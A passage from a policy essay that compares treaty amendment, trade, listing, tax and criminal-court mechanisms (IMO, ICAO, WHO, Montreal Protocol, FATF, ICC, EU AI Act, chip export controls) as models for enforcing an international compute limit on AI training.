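The process takes at least sixteen months from adoption. IMO's *MEPC.278(70)*, a resolution requiring large ships to report their fuel consumption, set 1 September 2017 as the deadline for objections and 1 March 2018 as the date of entry into force.

A state that opts out counts as a non-party only for that amendment and keeps its other duties under the treaty. Tacit acceptance therefore preserves each state's right to refuse, but Gehring observes that indifferent or inactive states become bound without doing anything. This makes amendment faster, but it also means that a state can take on a duty because an understaffed ministry failed to respond.

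### Aviation: standards with a right to deviate

Civil aviation needs common rules even more than shipping does, because pilots and controllers from different countries have to understand each other immediately. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards for matters such as pilots' licences and air traffic control. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote, or 24 of the Council's 36 elected member states. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's 193 members disapprove, which seems never to have happened.

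Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard can deviate from it without anyone's permission by notifying ICAO of the difference. But the other members learn about the deviation, and they have to recognise the state's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Deviating can therefore limit where the state's airlines can fly. When the US aviation authority found in 2021 that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards, it barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States for more than two years.

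Over the high seas, states may not deviate from the rules of the air. This makes sense because a country that chooses its own rules there endangers everyone who passes through. AI rules could similarly let states vary the paperwork for licensing a developer but not the security requirements for model weights, because criminals anywhere could use a dangerous model stolen in one country.

### Health: an alarm the affected state cannot stop

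Unlike the other bodies described here, the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt regulations on the international spread of disease, through a Health Assembly in which every member has a vote. Members accept these regulations tacitly. Under Article 22 of WHO's constitution, the regulations bind all members except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. The current version, the International Health Regulations of 2005, requires its 196 parties to detect outbreaks and report serious ones to WHO within 24 hours of assessing them.

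The regulations also let one official, the Director-General, declare a public health emergency of international concern without the consent of the state where the outbreak is happening. The Director-General must first consult that state. If the two have not agreed within 48 hours, a committee of experts gives its advice and the Director-General decides. WHO can use information from sources other than the government, although it has to ask the government to verify it.

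The Director-General isn't bound by the experts' advice either. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not reached a consensus. Overruling a determined government would be harder, and no Director-General appears to have done so openly. In 2014 WHO waited more than four months after Guinea confirmed its Ebola outbreak before declaring an emergency. The Associated Press later published internal emails in which officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries.

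States have probably accepted this power because a declaration doesn't oblige them to do anything. It lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which governments can ignore and which lapse after three months unless renewed. In January 2020 WHO advised against travel restrictions over the new coronavirus, and many governments imposed them anyway. A declaration can still hurt the affected country by deterring tourists and investors.

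### How the United States stopped a shipping rule

Powerful states have found ways to escape even these procedures. The clearest recent case is IMO's Net-Zero Framework, a plan to add a price on greenhouse gas emissions to MARPOL. Ships whose fuel did not meet set standards would pay into an IMO fund that would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries.

American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters, but 63 delegations endorsed the draft anyway, as Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) report in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet warned that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the measure passed, according to E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax*. A few days before the October meeting, the administration listed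 possible penalties, including sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions for crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025).

At the meeting, opponents first challenged the procedure. When MARPOL's parties adopt an amendment, they can require express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that many states supported using this option. Using it would probably have delayed the framework for years or stopped it. Before the parties could vote on the option, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to the ship inspection company Bureau Veritas.

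The adjournment shows how much depends on which question is put to a vote, because the framework's supporters needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it, while its opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone the decision. If the 106 states had voted the same way on the framework itself, 46 percent would have supported it. This figure probably understates the support, since some states that voted to adjourn may have wanted more time to find a compromise. BIMCO notes that many states had abstained in April, when support was already "less than impressive". American threats were therefore probably not the only cause of the adjournment.

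The United States fought hard against the rules even though it could have opted out, but American ships could still have faced them in foreign ports. Under MARPOL, parties must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own, and a state that opts out of an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. Shipping companies would also have passed on most of their costs, though Zaritsky and Patrick cite an estimate of only about $15 per American a year by 2030. They attribute the resistance more to the idea of a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends, an objection that opting out would not have resolved.

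The IMO had planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December 2026, but the session never reconvened. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reports that the United States made that statement to an industry convention in November. Most parties still backed the framework, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), but the regular committee approved the outline of a weaker package as the basis for further talks. One option in that package would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into the fund.

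*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that negotiations on the new text will continue in April. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out. Unity matters in practice because IMO has no enforcement powers of its own and relies on governments to inspect ships.

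Here a powerful dissenter put pressure on the majority, the opposite of what one would expect under majority voting. The threats may have been lawful, since the judgment in Nicaragua's case suggests that economic pressure of this kind often is.

### Rejection and exit at the WHO

The United States could not stop the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations, so it rejected them and left the World Health Organization (WHO). The World Health Assembly had adopted the amendments by consensus in June 2024, while President Biden was in office. They added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and provisions on fairer access to medical products, but WHO's recommendations remained non-binding.

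On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the Trump administration rejected the amendments, arguing that they would give WHO too much influence over American health policy. The amendments came into force for most other parties that September. Up to this point the procedure worked as intended, since the United States was not bound by them and no other party had to wait for it.

By then the United States had also given notice that it was leaving WHO. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for that year. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in dues still unpaid. WHO planned to cut almost a quarter of its staff, partly because it had lost its largest donor.

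In late 2026 the amended regulations therefore bind most of the world but not the United States, and it is uncertain whether the older version still binds the United States. Parties to the regulations are normally WHO members, although a non-member can choose to join. Of the four systems, the ozone and aviation procedures still operate much as designed, the health rules have lost a major member, and the shipping framework is not yet law.

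### One vote under four rules

To compare how each procedure would work for AI, suppose a compute agreement has 60 parties, ten of which host large AI computing sites. The parties vote on lowering the limit from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP. Four hosts vote for the change and six against. Of the other fifty parties, 38 vote for it, six against, and six abstain. The change receives 42 of the 54 votes cast, or 78 percent.

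| Rule | Does the lower limit pass? | Parties bound | Hosts bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes, binding on all | Yes | 60 | 10 |
| Two-thirds of votes and a majority of hosts | No | 0 | 0 |
| Tacit acceptance, if all who voted against object | Yes | 48 | 4 |
| Ordinary amendment, if only supporters ratify | Yes, once enough states ratify | 42 | 4 |

Tacit acceptance binds 80 percent of the countries, but not the six hosts that object, whose behaviour the vote was meant to change. If those six have 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, the new, lower limit covers less than a third of it. If the agreement also copied MARPOL's tonnage test, with computing capacity in place of tonnage, their objections would block the new limit for everyone.

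The rule requiring a majority of hosts is modelled on the one that protects developing and developed countries under the Montreal Protocol. It gives the hosts a veto as a group but not individually. Supporters would need to win over two of the six opponents, or persuade three of them to abstain, which would leave four hosts in favour and three against. This is much easier than winning over a particular permanent member of the Security Council.

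One can still question whether those who create a risk should be able to block a limit on it. The hosts would argue that they bear most of the cost and know the most about the technology. The other fifty countries could reply that their people face the same danger and receive less of the profit. A compromise would be to require support from only a third of the hosts. The proposal would then pass, but one that almost every host opposed would fail.

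### Speed, fairness and exit

The plain two-thirds rule is formally the strongest, but the result may not last because an outvoted state can usually leave. If all six hosts that voted against the lower limit withdrew, the agreement would have 54 parties, including four hosts. The new limit would bind as many hosts as under tacit acceptance, but the outcome would be worse because the other six would have no limit at all, instead of still having to respect the old one.

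Some treaties make leaving slow, which gives the other parties time to negotiate. A party to the Montreal Protocol, for example, has to give a year's notice. Under the IMO's founding convention, by contrast, a member that objects to an amendment can leave on the day the amendment takes effect, according to the text in the legal database i-law. Amendments to the convention bind all members twelve months after two-thirds of them accept, as the United Nations Treaty Series shows for a set that came into force in 1982.

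A right to leave immediately is fairer to a state that faces a change it never expected, but it would be dangerous in a compute agreement. A government could remain a member while it prepared a training run, then leave on the day it was ready to start. Even a year's notice might not be enough, because the 100,000-chip cluster considered earlier would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

The legal procedures also look slow at that pace. An adjustment on the Montreal model takes at least a year, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and another six months after the decision. In that time, the cluster could complete three runs at the old limit. Tacit acceptance on the MARPOL model takes at least 22 months, long enough for almost six runs. Only WHO's alarm operates in days, and it is not legally binding.

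An AI agreement could address this by setting a faster procedure for urgent decisions. A small body might be allowed to order a pause of, say, sixty days, which would lapse unless the full membership confirmed it. States could leave permanent changes to a slower vote. The small body would have more power than states gave WHO's Director-General, so they would probably insist on a right to be heard and quick independent review.

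### Does advance consent become a fiction?

A government that agreed to a treaty body's procedure may still object that it never agreed to this kind of decision. The objection is strongest when the body's task has grown over time and leaving is hard. Benvenisti and Downs quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared the consent of most states to that of a computer user accepting an operating system upgrade. The user clicks the button but cannot negotiate and can hardly keep the old version.

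The shipping framework gives some support to this objection. Several governments felt that a large fund went beyond what they had accepted in a treaty about pollution from ships. In a working group in November 2026, the United States reportedly said that IMO "is not the World Bank" (Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026)). Other delegations argued that mandatory contributions fell outside the relevant annex of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

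Under MARPOL, an amendment to an annex must relate to the substance of that annex and be consistent with the main treaty. IMO's legal staff advised that the framework could meet this condition if the parties so decided, but this reasoning lets the majority decide the extent of its own powers. The opponents' legal argument therefore has some basis, although many of them also had a commercial interest in selling oil.

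States have sometimes enforced such limits themselves. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, tried to ban exports from rich to poor countries by a simple decision. Scott reports that some parties doubted the meeting could change their duties this way, and a year later the parties adopted the ban again as a formal amendment. The amendment bound only states that had agreed to it, but it did not enter into force until December 2019, 24 years after it was adopted.

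The objection has much less force when a state can opt out of the particular decision, provided it notices the deadline and other members do not punish it for refusing. The objection matters most under the Montreal model, which has no opt-out. Its force there depends on what a government could have foreseen when it joined. Adjustments to the schedule for a listed chemical were easy to foresee. A modest reduction in a compute limit would be too, but not a cut to 10^20 FLOP, which would cover ordinary university projects.

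The drafters of a compute agreement could write the boundaries of the majority's power into it. They might let a majority move the compute limit between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP for every member, but require fresh ratification for anything lower. A mandate this narrow may not cover new dangers. If developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with far less computation, a body that could only adjust the limit within that range would be regulating the wrong thing. States could then add new subjects through tacit acceptance, which is slower and leaves gaps but lets each state refuse.

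Advance consent therefore still counts as consent, but it weakens as decisions move away from what states had reason to expect. Renewing it periodically, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest, would keep it stronger but would also give every dissatisfied government a regular opportunity to leave.

### The host that never joined

None of these procedures can bind the host in the test case, because it has not ratified the compute agreement. Even a unanimous vote of sixty would not change the host's legal obligations, whether it is the small state in version A or the permanent member in version B.

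A warning, by contrast, does not depend on the host state having a duty. An AI agency with a power like that of WHO's Director-General could, without the host's agreement, tell its members that a training run there was dangerous and advise them how to protect themselves. It would have to rely on evidence gathered from outside the host state. The host might lose investors and partners because of the warning, but it would have no legal obligation to stop the run.

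The voting rule may also affect whether the host joins. A small state with one large data centre might accept a rule requiring a majority of hosts, because other hosts would share its interests, but refuse to join if countries with no AI industry could outvote it. A permanent member would probably ask for more, such as an opt-out or a veto of its own. If the other states refuse, they need a way to make staying outside less attractive, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

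## Reaching outsiders through markets and courts

The members of a compute agreement cannot impose a duty on a host state that stays outside it, but they control their own borders. Without the host's permission, they can stop trading with it, tax its companies or keep their products out, and arrest its citizens for crimes committed on members' territory. If the host eventually joins to get its trade back, it consents under pressure.

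### Trade for members only

The Montreal Protocol, whose parties can vote to tighten its limits, also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. According to UNEP's text of *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the first group of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990, and exports to them from 1 January 1993. Parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-parties. They agreed not to subsidise, finance or insure exports of equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals.

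A country outside the Protocol could keep making the chemicals, but it lost many of its customers and suppliers. The trade ban reduced the reward for free riding (benefiting from other states' restraint without sharing the cost). *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* recommends that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider a similar ban for the same reason.

Article 4 exempts a non-party from the trade ban if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data. This makes the ban fairer, because a government that objects to the treaty for reasons other than its limits can keep trading without joining. With a similar exemption in a compute agreement, the host could trade normally without ever signing, provided it stayed under the limit and let the members check.

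Every UN member has since joined the Protocol, but the trade ban was only part of the reason. Industry found substitutes, and a fund covered many of developing countries' costs. Customs controls also had a limit. Article 4 required the parties to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Customs officers would face the same difficulty with goods designed with the help of a forbidden AI model.

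### Lists that banks take seriously

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, which are not legally binding. Its lists give that promise much of its force. The procedure works roughly as follows:

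1. Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work in practice.
2. If the results are bad enough, the country usually has a year to fix its most serious problems.
3. If it makes too little progress, FATF's members put it on the "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government.
4. Once the country has completed the plan, assessors visit to confirm the changes, and the members take it off the list.

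The members update the lists three times a year and decide by consensus. They ask all countries to take protective measures against those on a separate "blacklist", which has long included Iran and North Korea.

Grey-listing works through banks, which fear fines and lost licences, although it does not prohibit anyone from doing business with the listed country. When South Africa faced listing, the fund manager Sandy McGregor told the financial news service Moonstone that countries only had to apply extra care to transactions. But McGregor said that compliance departments follow checklists, so in practice a listing holds back foreign capital and raises costs.

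*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF gray-lists a country. Because FATF lists countries whose weak institutions might deter investors anyway, the paper used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to allow for. For a country with a $100 billion economy, the loss would be $7.6 billion, probably more than the price of the 100,000 chips in the test case.

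I would not rely on the exact figure.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, point out that firms may react during the evaluation, before any listing. Comparing the months before and after the listing would then miss part of the effect. But no statistical method can fully separate the effect of a listing from the effects of the troubles that led to it. Listing probably does have an effect, though its size is uncertain.

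An AI agency could publish a similar list of countries that fail to supervise large training runs. Lenders, insurers and cloud companies might then become cautious about those countries without a government order. But a bank avoids a grey-listed country partly because its own regulator punishes mistakes, and no regulator yet punishes a bank for financing an unsafe training run.

### A tax that follows the company

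The global minimum tax put pressure on states that did not join by letting other countries tax their companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate. A country with a lower rate can collect the difference itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither country charges 15 percent, another country can collect the tax under the undertaxed profits rule, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* explains.

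Suppose a company earns $100 million through a subsidiary in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent, and its home state has not joined the deal. The missing tax is $10 million. Under the backstop, other countries where the group operates can together collect that money, even though the profit arose elsewhere. The home state therefore cannot protect its company by staying outside, and it loses revenue it could have collected itself, which gives it a good reason to adopt the tax.

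The US Congress responded to the backstop by considering a retaliatory tax, known as Section 899, on investors and companies from countries that applied it to American firms. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups, and the United States dropped the threat, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The OECD published the detailed arrangement on 5 January 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). The arrangement exempts groups with an American parent from both the income inclusion rule and the backstop for financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026.

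The minimum tax itself survives. According to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026), countries can still charge American groups a top-up tax on profits earned locally, and this will become the main way of enforcing the minimum in most cases. Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) notes that the EU has confirmed that it applies the exemption. Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* reports that the OECD will study the effects through 2029.

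In principle, any country with suitable minimum taxes of its own can qualify for the exemption, though only the United States had done so when the package came out. The US exemption is defensible because the country taxes its multinationals' foreign profits under its own rules. But a small country with a similar complaint could not have threatened Europe's investors, and would probably have waited much longer for an answer.

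### Trying people, not states

Courts can also reach outsiders by trying individuals. The International Criminal Court (ICC), founded by the Rome Statute of 1998, has 125 member states and tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, under narrower rules, aggression. It can try members' nationals for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). It convicted Bosco Ntaganda, a Rwandan, of crimes in the Democratic Republic of Congo, although Rwanda had not joined.

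The territorial rule was a compromise. *Conferred Jurisdiction of the ICC* (Sadat, 2023) describes how Germany wanted the court to be able to try anyone found in a member state, wherever the crime took place, while the United States wanted to require consent from both the state where the crime occurred and the accused's own state. The American proposal would have let a government protect its soldiers everywhere by not joining. The conference rejected it and adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

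The American objection relied on the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the conference, replied that the statute imposes nothing on non-parties and only confirms that people are subject to the criminal law of the places they travel to. Kenya, for example, can try a French tourist for robbing a shop there without France's permission. On Kirsch's view, Kenya may also join with other states and let a shared court hold the trial.

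I find this reply largely convincing for ordinary soldiers and officials.

David Scheffer, who made the American objection as a diplomat in 1998, wrote in 2020 that it now held "very little credibility". The United States supported the ICC's investigation of Russians for crimes in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member. Sekulow and Ash still defend the objection in *The Issue of ICC Jurisdiction Over Nationals of Non-Consenting, Non-Party States* (2020).

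A narrower version of the objection deserves more attention. When a court tries a general for carrying out government policy, it may in effect judge the government. The legal scholar Madeline Morris argued that this turns a criminal trial into a dispute between states, which would require the consent of both. Dapo Akande, another scholar, rejects the general American objection but thinks members cannot give the court power over a non-party's serving head of state, because they have no such power themselves. Sadat replies that the court's authority comes from international law and its founding treaty, so it need not match the powers of any national court.

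The Security Council can extend the court's jurisdiction further by referring a situation in a country that never joined, as it did for Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. The Darfur referral led to the conviction of a Sudanese militia leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, in October 2025. Three permanent members of the Council, China, Russia and the United States, have not joined the court, but they can vote to refer situations in other countries and veto any referral of their own.

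The court also has no police. Sudan's former president Omar al-Bashir travelled to several member states after the court issued a warrant in 2009, and none of them arrested him. Vladimir Putin, also under a warrant, stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023, but he visited Mongolia, another member, a year later and was not arrested. A warrant can make travel awkward for a powerful person, but an arrest depends on the governments of the countries they visit.

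### What American sanctions did to the court

The United States has tried to stop the court with economic sanctions. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on ICC officials, and the government has since sanctioned more than a dozen judges and prosecutors, according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"* (2026). In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch and three other organisations had sued over the sanctions a week earlier.

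On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that either the court would end its threats "or we will end the ICC", as Lee (2026) reports in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*. American companies and individuals have about six months to end their business with the court, and the full sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027.

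A court in the Netherlands is vulnerable because it buys services that depend on American firms. *The US lawfare against the international justice system* (Coalition for the International Criminal Court, 2026) argues that the worldwide reach of American banking and information technology gives domestic US measures global effect. A European bank might close a judge's account to avoid trouble with its American partners, even though no European law requires it to.

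The earlier sanctions already hampered the court's work. Kay, Maloney and Kalokwera report in *How sanctions imposed by Trump are taking a toll* that the sanctions obstructed Americans who were trying to prosecute cases there. But the sanctions did not make the court give in, and may have won it some sympathy. Patryk Labuda, a professor of international law, told Courthouse News that in some ways they bolstered the court's credibility.

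Member states have so far refused the main American demand, that the court leave non-members' nationals alone. On 7 December 2026 they unanimously agreed to form a contact group of up to eleven members to negotiate with non-members, but did not adopt the limits Washington wanted, as van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*. Some diplomats said privately that the members could clarify the rules on sitting leaders of non-member states, so members might still compromise where the legal objection is strongest.

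In November Rubio complained that the court claims to override the laws of states, "even those who never signed up for it". He also warned that if it tried to enforce its decisions on Americans, the answer would probably resemble a Roman general's: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords". In *Inside the Trump Administration’s War on the International Criminal Court*, Gate (2026) reads this as a threat of military force.

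Some Democrats share this grievance with Rubio's party. Just Security's *The State Department's Campaign Against the ICC Rests on a Misunderstanding* (2026) notes that 45 House Democrats voted for sanctions in 2025. The article defends the court's jurisdiction on the ground that the United States itself prosecutes foreigners for crimes on American soil, but it warns the court's supporters not to dismiss the unease. An AI agency that punished people from non-member states would meet the same resentment, even if its legal position were sound.

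For now, criminal law would add little in the test case. The ICC has no jurisdiction over unsafe AI development as such. The members could make it a crime in their own law, but the engineers are working in the host state and have not yet harmed anyone abroad. If the system later wrecked a hospital in a member state, that state could claim jurisdiction because the harm occurred there, much as Turkey did in the Lotus case. Until then, under ordinary territorial principles, that state could only warn the engineers that they might be prosecuted later.

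### Selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act also relies on territory, but its reach depends on where a company sells its product. A developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must follow the Act wherever its offices are. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

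Market rules reach foreign companies without their governments' consent, and few people would call this intervention. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, just as a foreign carmaker has to fit the required brakes. Some companies apply the strictest market's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. Others hold the product back, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU, saying that the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

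In the test case, the Act would miss the most dangerous possibilities. It generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so the host's developer could train above the compute limit and keep the model for its own use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act also excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Europe can use access to its customers to influence companies that want to sell chatbots there, but this gives it almost no influence over a government seeking a weapon.

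### Certifying countries and cutting off chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023, cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025) combines several of these tools. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and audit whether each country has the laws and regulators to enforce them. The organization would certify countries and other jurisdictions, leaving national authorities to supervise individual companies. ICAO already audits national aviation authorities in a similar way.

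Certified states would ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI was part of the supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and co-authors suggest that certification could require states to apply both bans. A member that kept supplying an outsider would then risk losing its own access to chips and markets, which would make it harder for one exporter to undermine the others for profit.

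The import ban is the weaker part of the plan. A customs officer cannot see whether an uncertified model helped design a machine or wrote part of its software. So many goods may soon involve AI that the ban could cover most trade, and the members would probably have to start with AI services and models themselves. The scheme also leaves out military AI, as its title indicates, so a host could try to move its project to the defence ministry. A chip ban would still affect that project unless the suppliers exempted military buyers.

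Chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies depend on each other. Typically, an American company designs a leading chip and a Taiwanese company makes it, partly with Dutch machines. Since 2020 the United States has increasingly applied its export rules to chips made abroad with American technology, so it can sometimes stop a sale between two foreign companies.

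The controls have nevertheless changed direction several times. The United States halted sales of certain Nvidia chips to China in April 2025 and decided to allow them again three months later (Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025)). On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a parent based in China, even if the buyer is outside China (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)). Yet between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved licences for more than 879,000 chips for China, which the records mark as approved but not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

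That number is large by the standards of the test case. A single cluster of all the chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second in practice, would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 13 days. It would probably take longer, since the approved chips may be slower and linking so many is difficult.

The newest rule, of 16 November 2026, concerns chips that stay outside the restricted country. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Chinese companies had been able to use American chips remotely by renting time in foreign data centres. The rule restricts sales to data centres that could provide such access. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with pending sales have 90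 days to get the new licences, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Any compute agreement would have to deal with remote access. If the host in the test case cannot buy chips, its developer can try to rent them in another country, so the members would have to check who is using each large data centre and for what. Under the November rule, data centres and exporters are to do some of this by examining their customers' owners. But the rule is meant to protect American security from particular countries. It does not address whether a training run is safe, and no international body has any say in it. For the same controls to serve an agreement, they would have to depend on the host's conduct, and the United States would have to accept an outside judgement about its exports.

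### Where pressure becomes unlawful

The International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment gives members considerable freedom to restrict trade with outsiders. The Court did not treat the American trade embargo against Nicaragua as unlawful intervention, and it said that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to.

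But the United States did have such an obligation, under a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with Nicaragua. The Court held that the embargo violated the treaty, but that the earlier cut in the sugar quota did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the judges did not accept that the embargo was necessary. Members should therefore check their treaties with the host before they stop any sales to it.

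Most states are also bound by World Trade Organization rules, which generally prohibit import and export bans and require members to treat each other equally. The rules allow exceptions for measures that protect life and health or conserve natural resources, as long as these measures do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation.

The shrimp dispute illustrates that condition. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had required all of them to adopt essentially its own programme. After the United States offered talks and accepted other methods that were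 equally effective, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

Members of an AI agreement could follow the same course by negotiating with the host first and letting it meet the safety goal in its own way. They would still have to show that the danger was real and that the ban reduced it.

They might instead rely on the WTO's security exception, which covers action a state "considers necessary" in situations such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine but held that judges can check whether an emergency exists. The United States denies that judges may review a state's decision to invoke the exception. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in 2022, but a final ruling would be hard to obtain because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019.

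A Security Council order would override these trade commitments. The rules on countermeasures could also excuse breaking them if the host state had first broken a duty of its own.

| Measure against the host | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Members refuse to sell it chips and have no trade treaty with it | Lawful |
| Members refuse to sell it chips although all of them belong to the WTO | Lawful only under an exception |
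| Members cut it off but supply another country that also exceeds the limit | Probably unjustified discrimination, unless the security exception applies |
| Members stop all trade, including food and medicine | Very hard to defend |
| Members threaten to invade unless it joins | Unlawful, and its signature is void |

Customary international law remains vague on whether a severe embargo counts as pressure or coercion. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to make another give up its sovereign rights. In October 2025, 165 states voted for a resolution against the American embargo on Cuba, and 7 voted against it. Such votes are not binding, but they suggest that many governments would set a lower threshold for coercion than the International Court of Justice did in 1986.

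International judges have been firmer about basic necessities. In 2018, in a case under another friendship treaty, the Court ordered the United States to stop its sanctions from hindering the supply of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. In the test case, a ban on chips is easier to justify than a general embargo, partly because it affects the training run more directly and the host's population less.

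### Rules written by rich clubs

A measure can satisfy trade law and still leave poor countries with rules they had no part in writing. FATF's members set standards for most of the world, and a small country cannot ignore the list without risking its access to foreign banks. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies, but it did better in other areas and never went on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed to blacklist Russia, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

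FATF has grey-listed some rich places, including Iceland and Monaco, and in 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on its members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. The poorest countries now normally face a listing review only if FATF's members see a significant risk, and they can get two years to improve. The changes reduce the burden on these countries but do not give them a vote on the standards.

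The same complaint would apply more strongly to a chip club, because its members would also profit from the restriction. If they already have the best models, a limit on newcomers protects their lead. The complaint would be weaker if countries without an AI industry helped write the standards and if certified countries could count on a supply of chips. The members would also have to show that one of their own could fail the audit. Otherwise, the club would do about as badly as the Security Council on the tests of fair say and equal application.

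### The same pressure on two hosts

Suppose the training run is worth 30 units to each host. The small state in version A loses 1 unit for every member that cuts trade with it. The permanent member in version B loses only 0.4 units, because it has a larger home market and more alternative partners.

| Members that cut trade | Loss to the small state | Loss to the permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 8 |
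| 40 | 40 | 16 |
| 60 | 60 | 24 |

With these invented numbers, the small state has a reason to stop once more than 30 members act together, while the permanent member carries on even if all 60 act. The first members to act therefore achieve little on their own, and a credible promise that others will follow may be more effective than an early embargo by a few.

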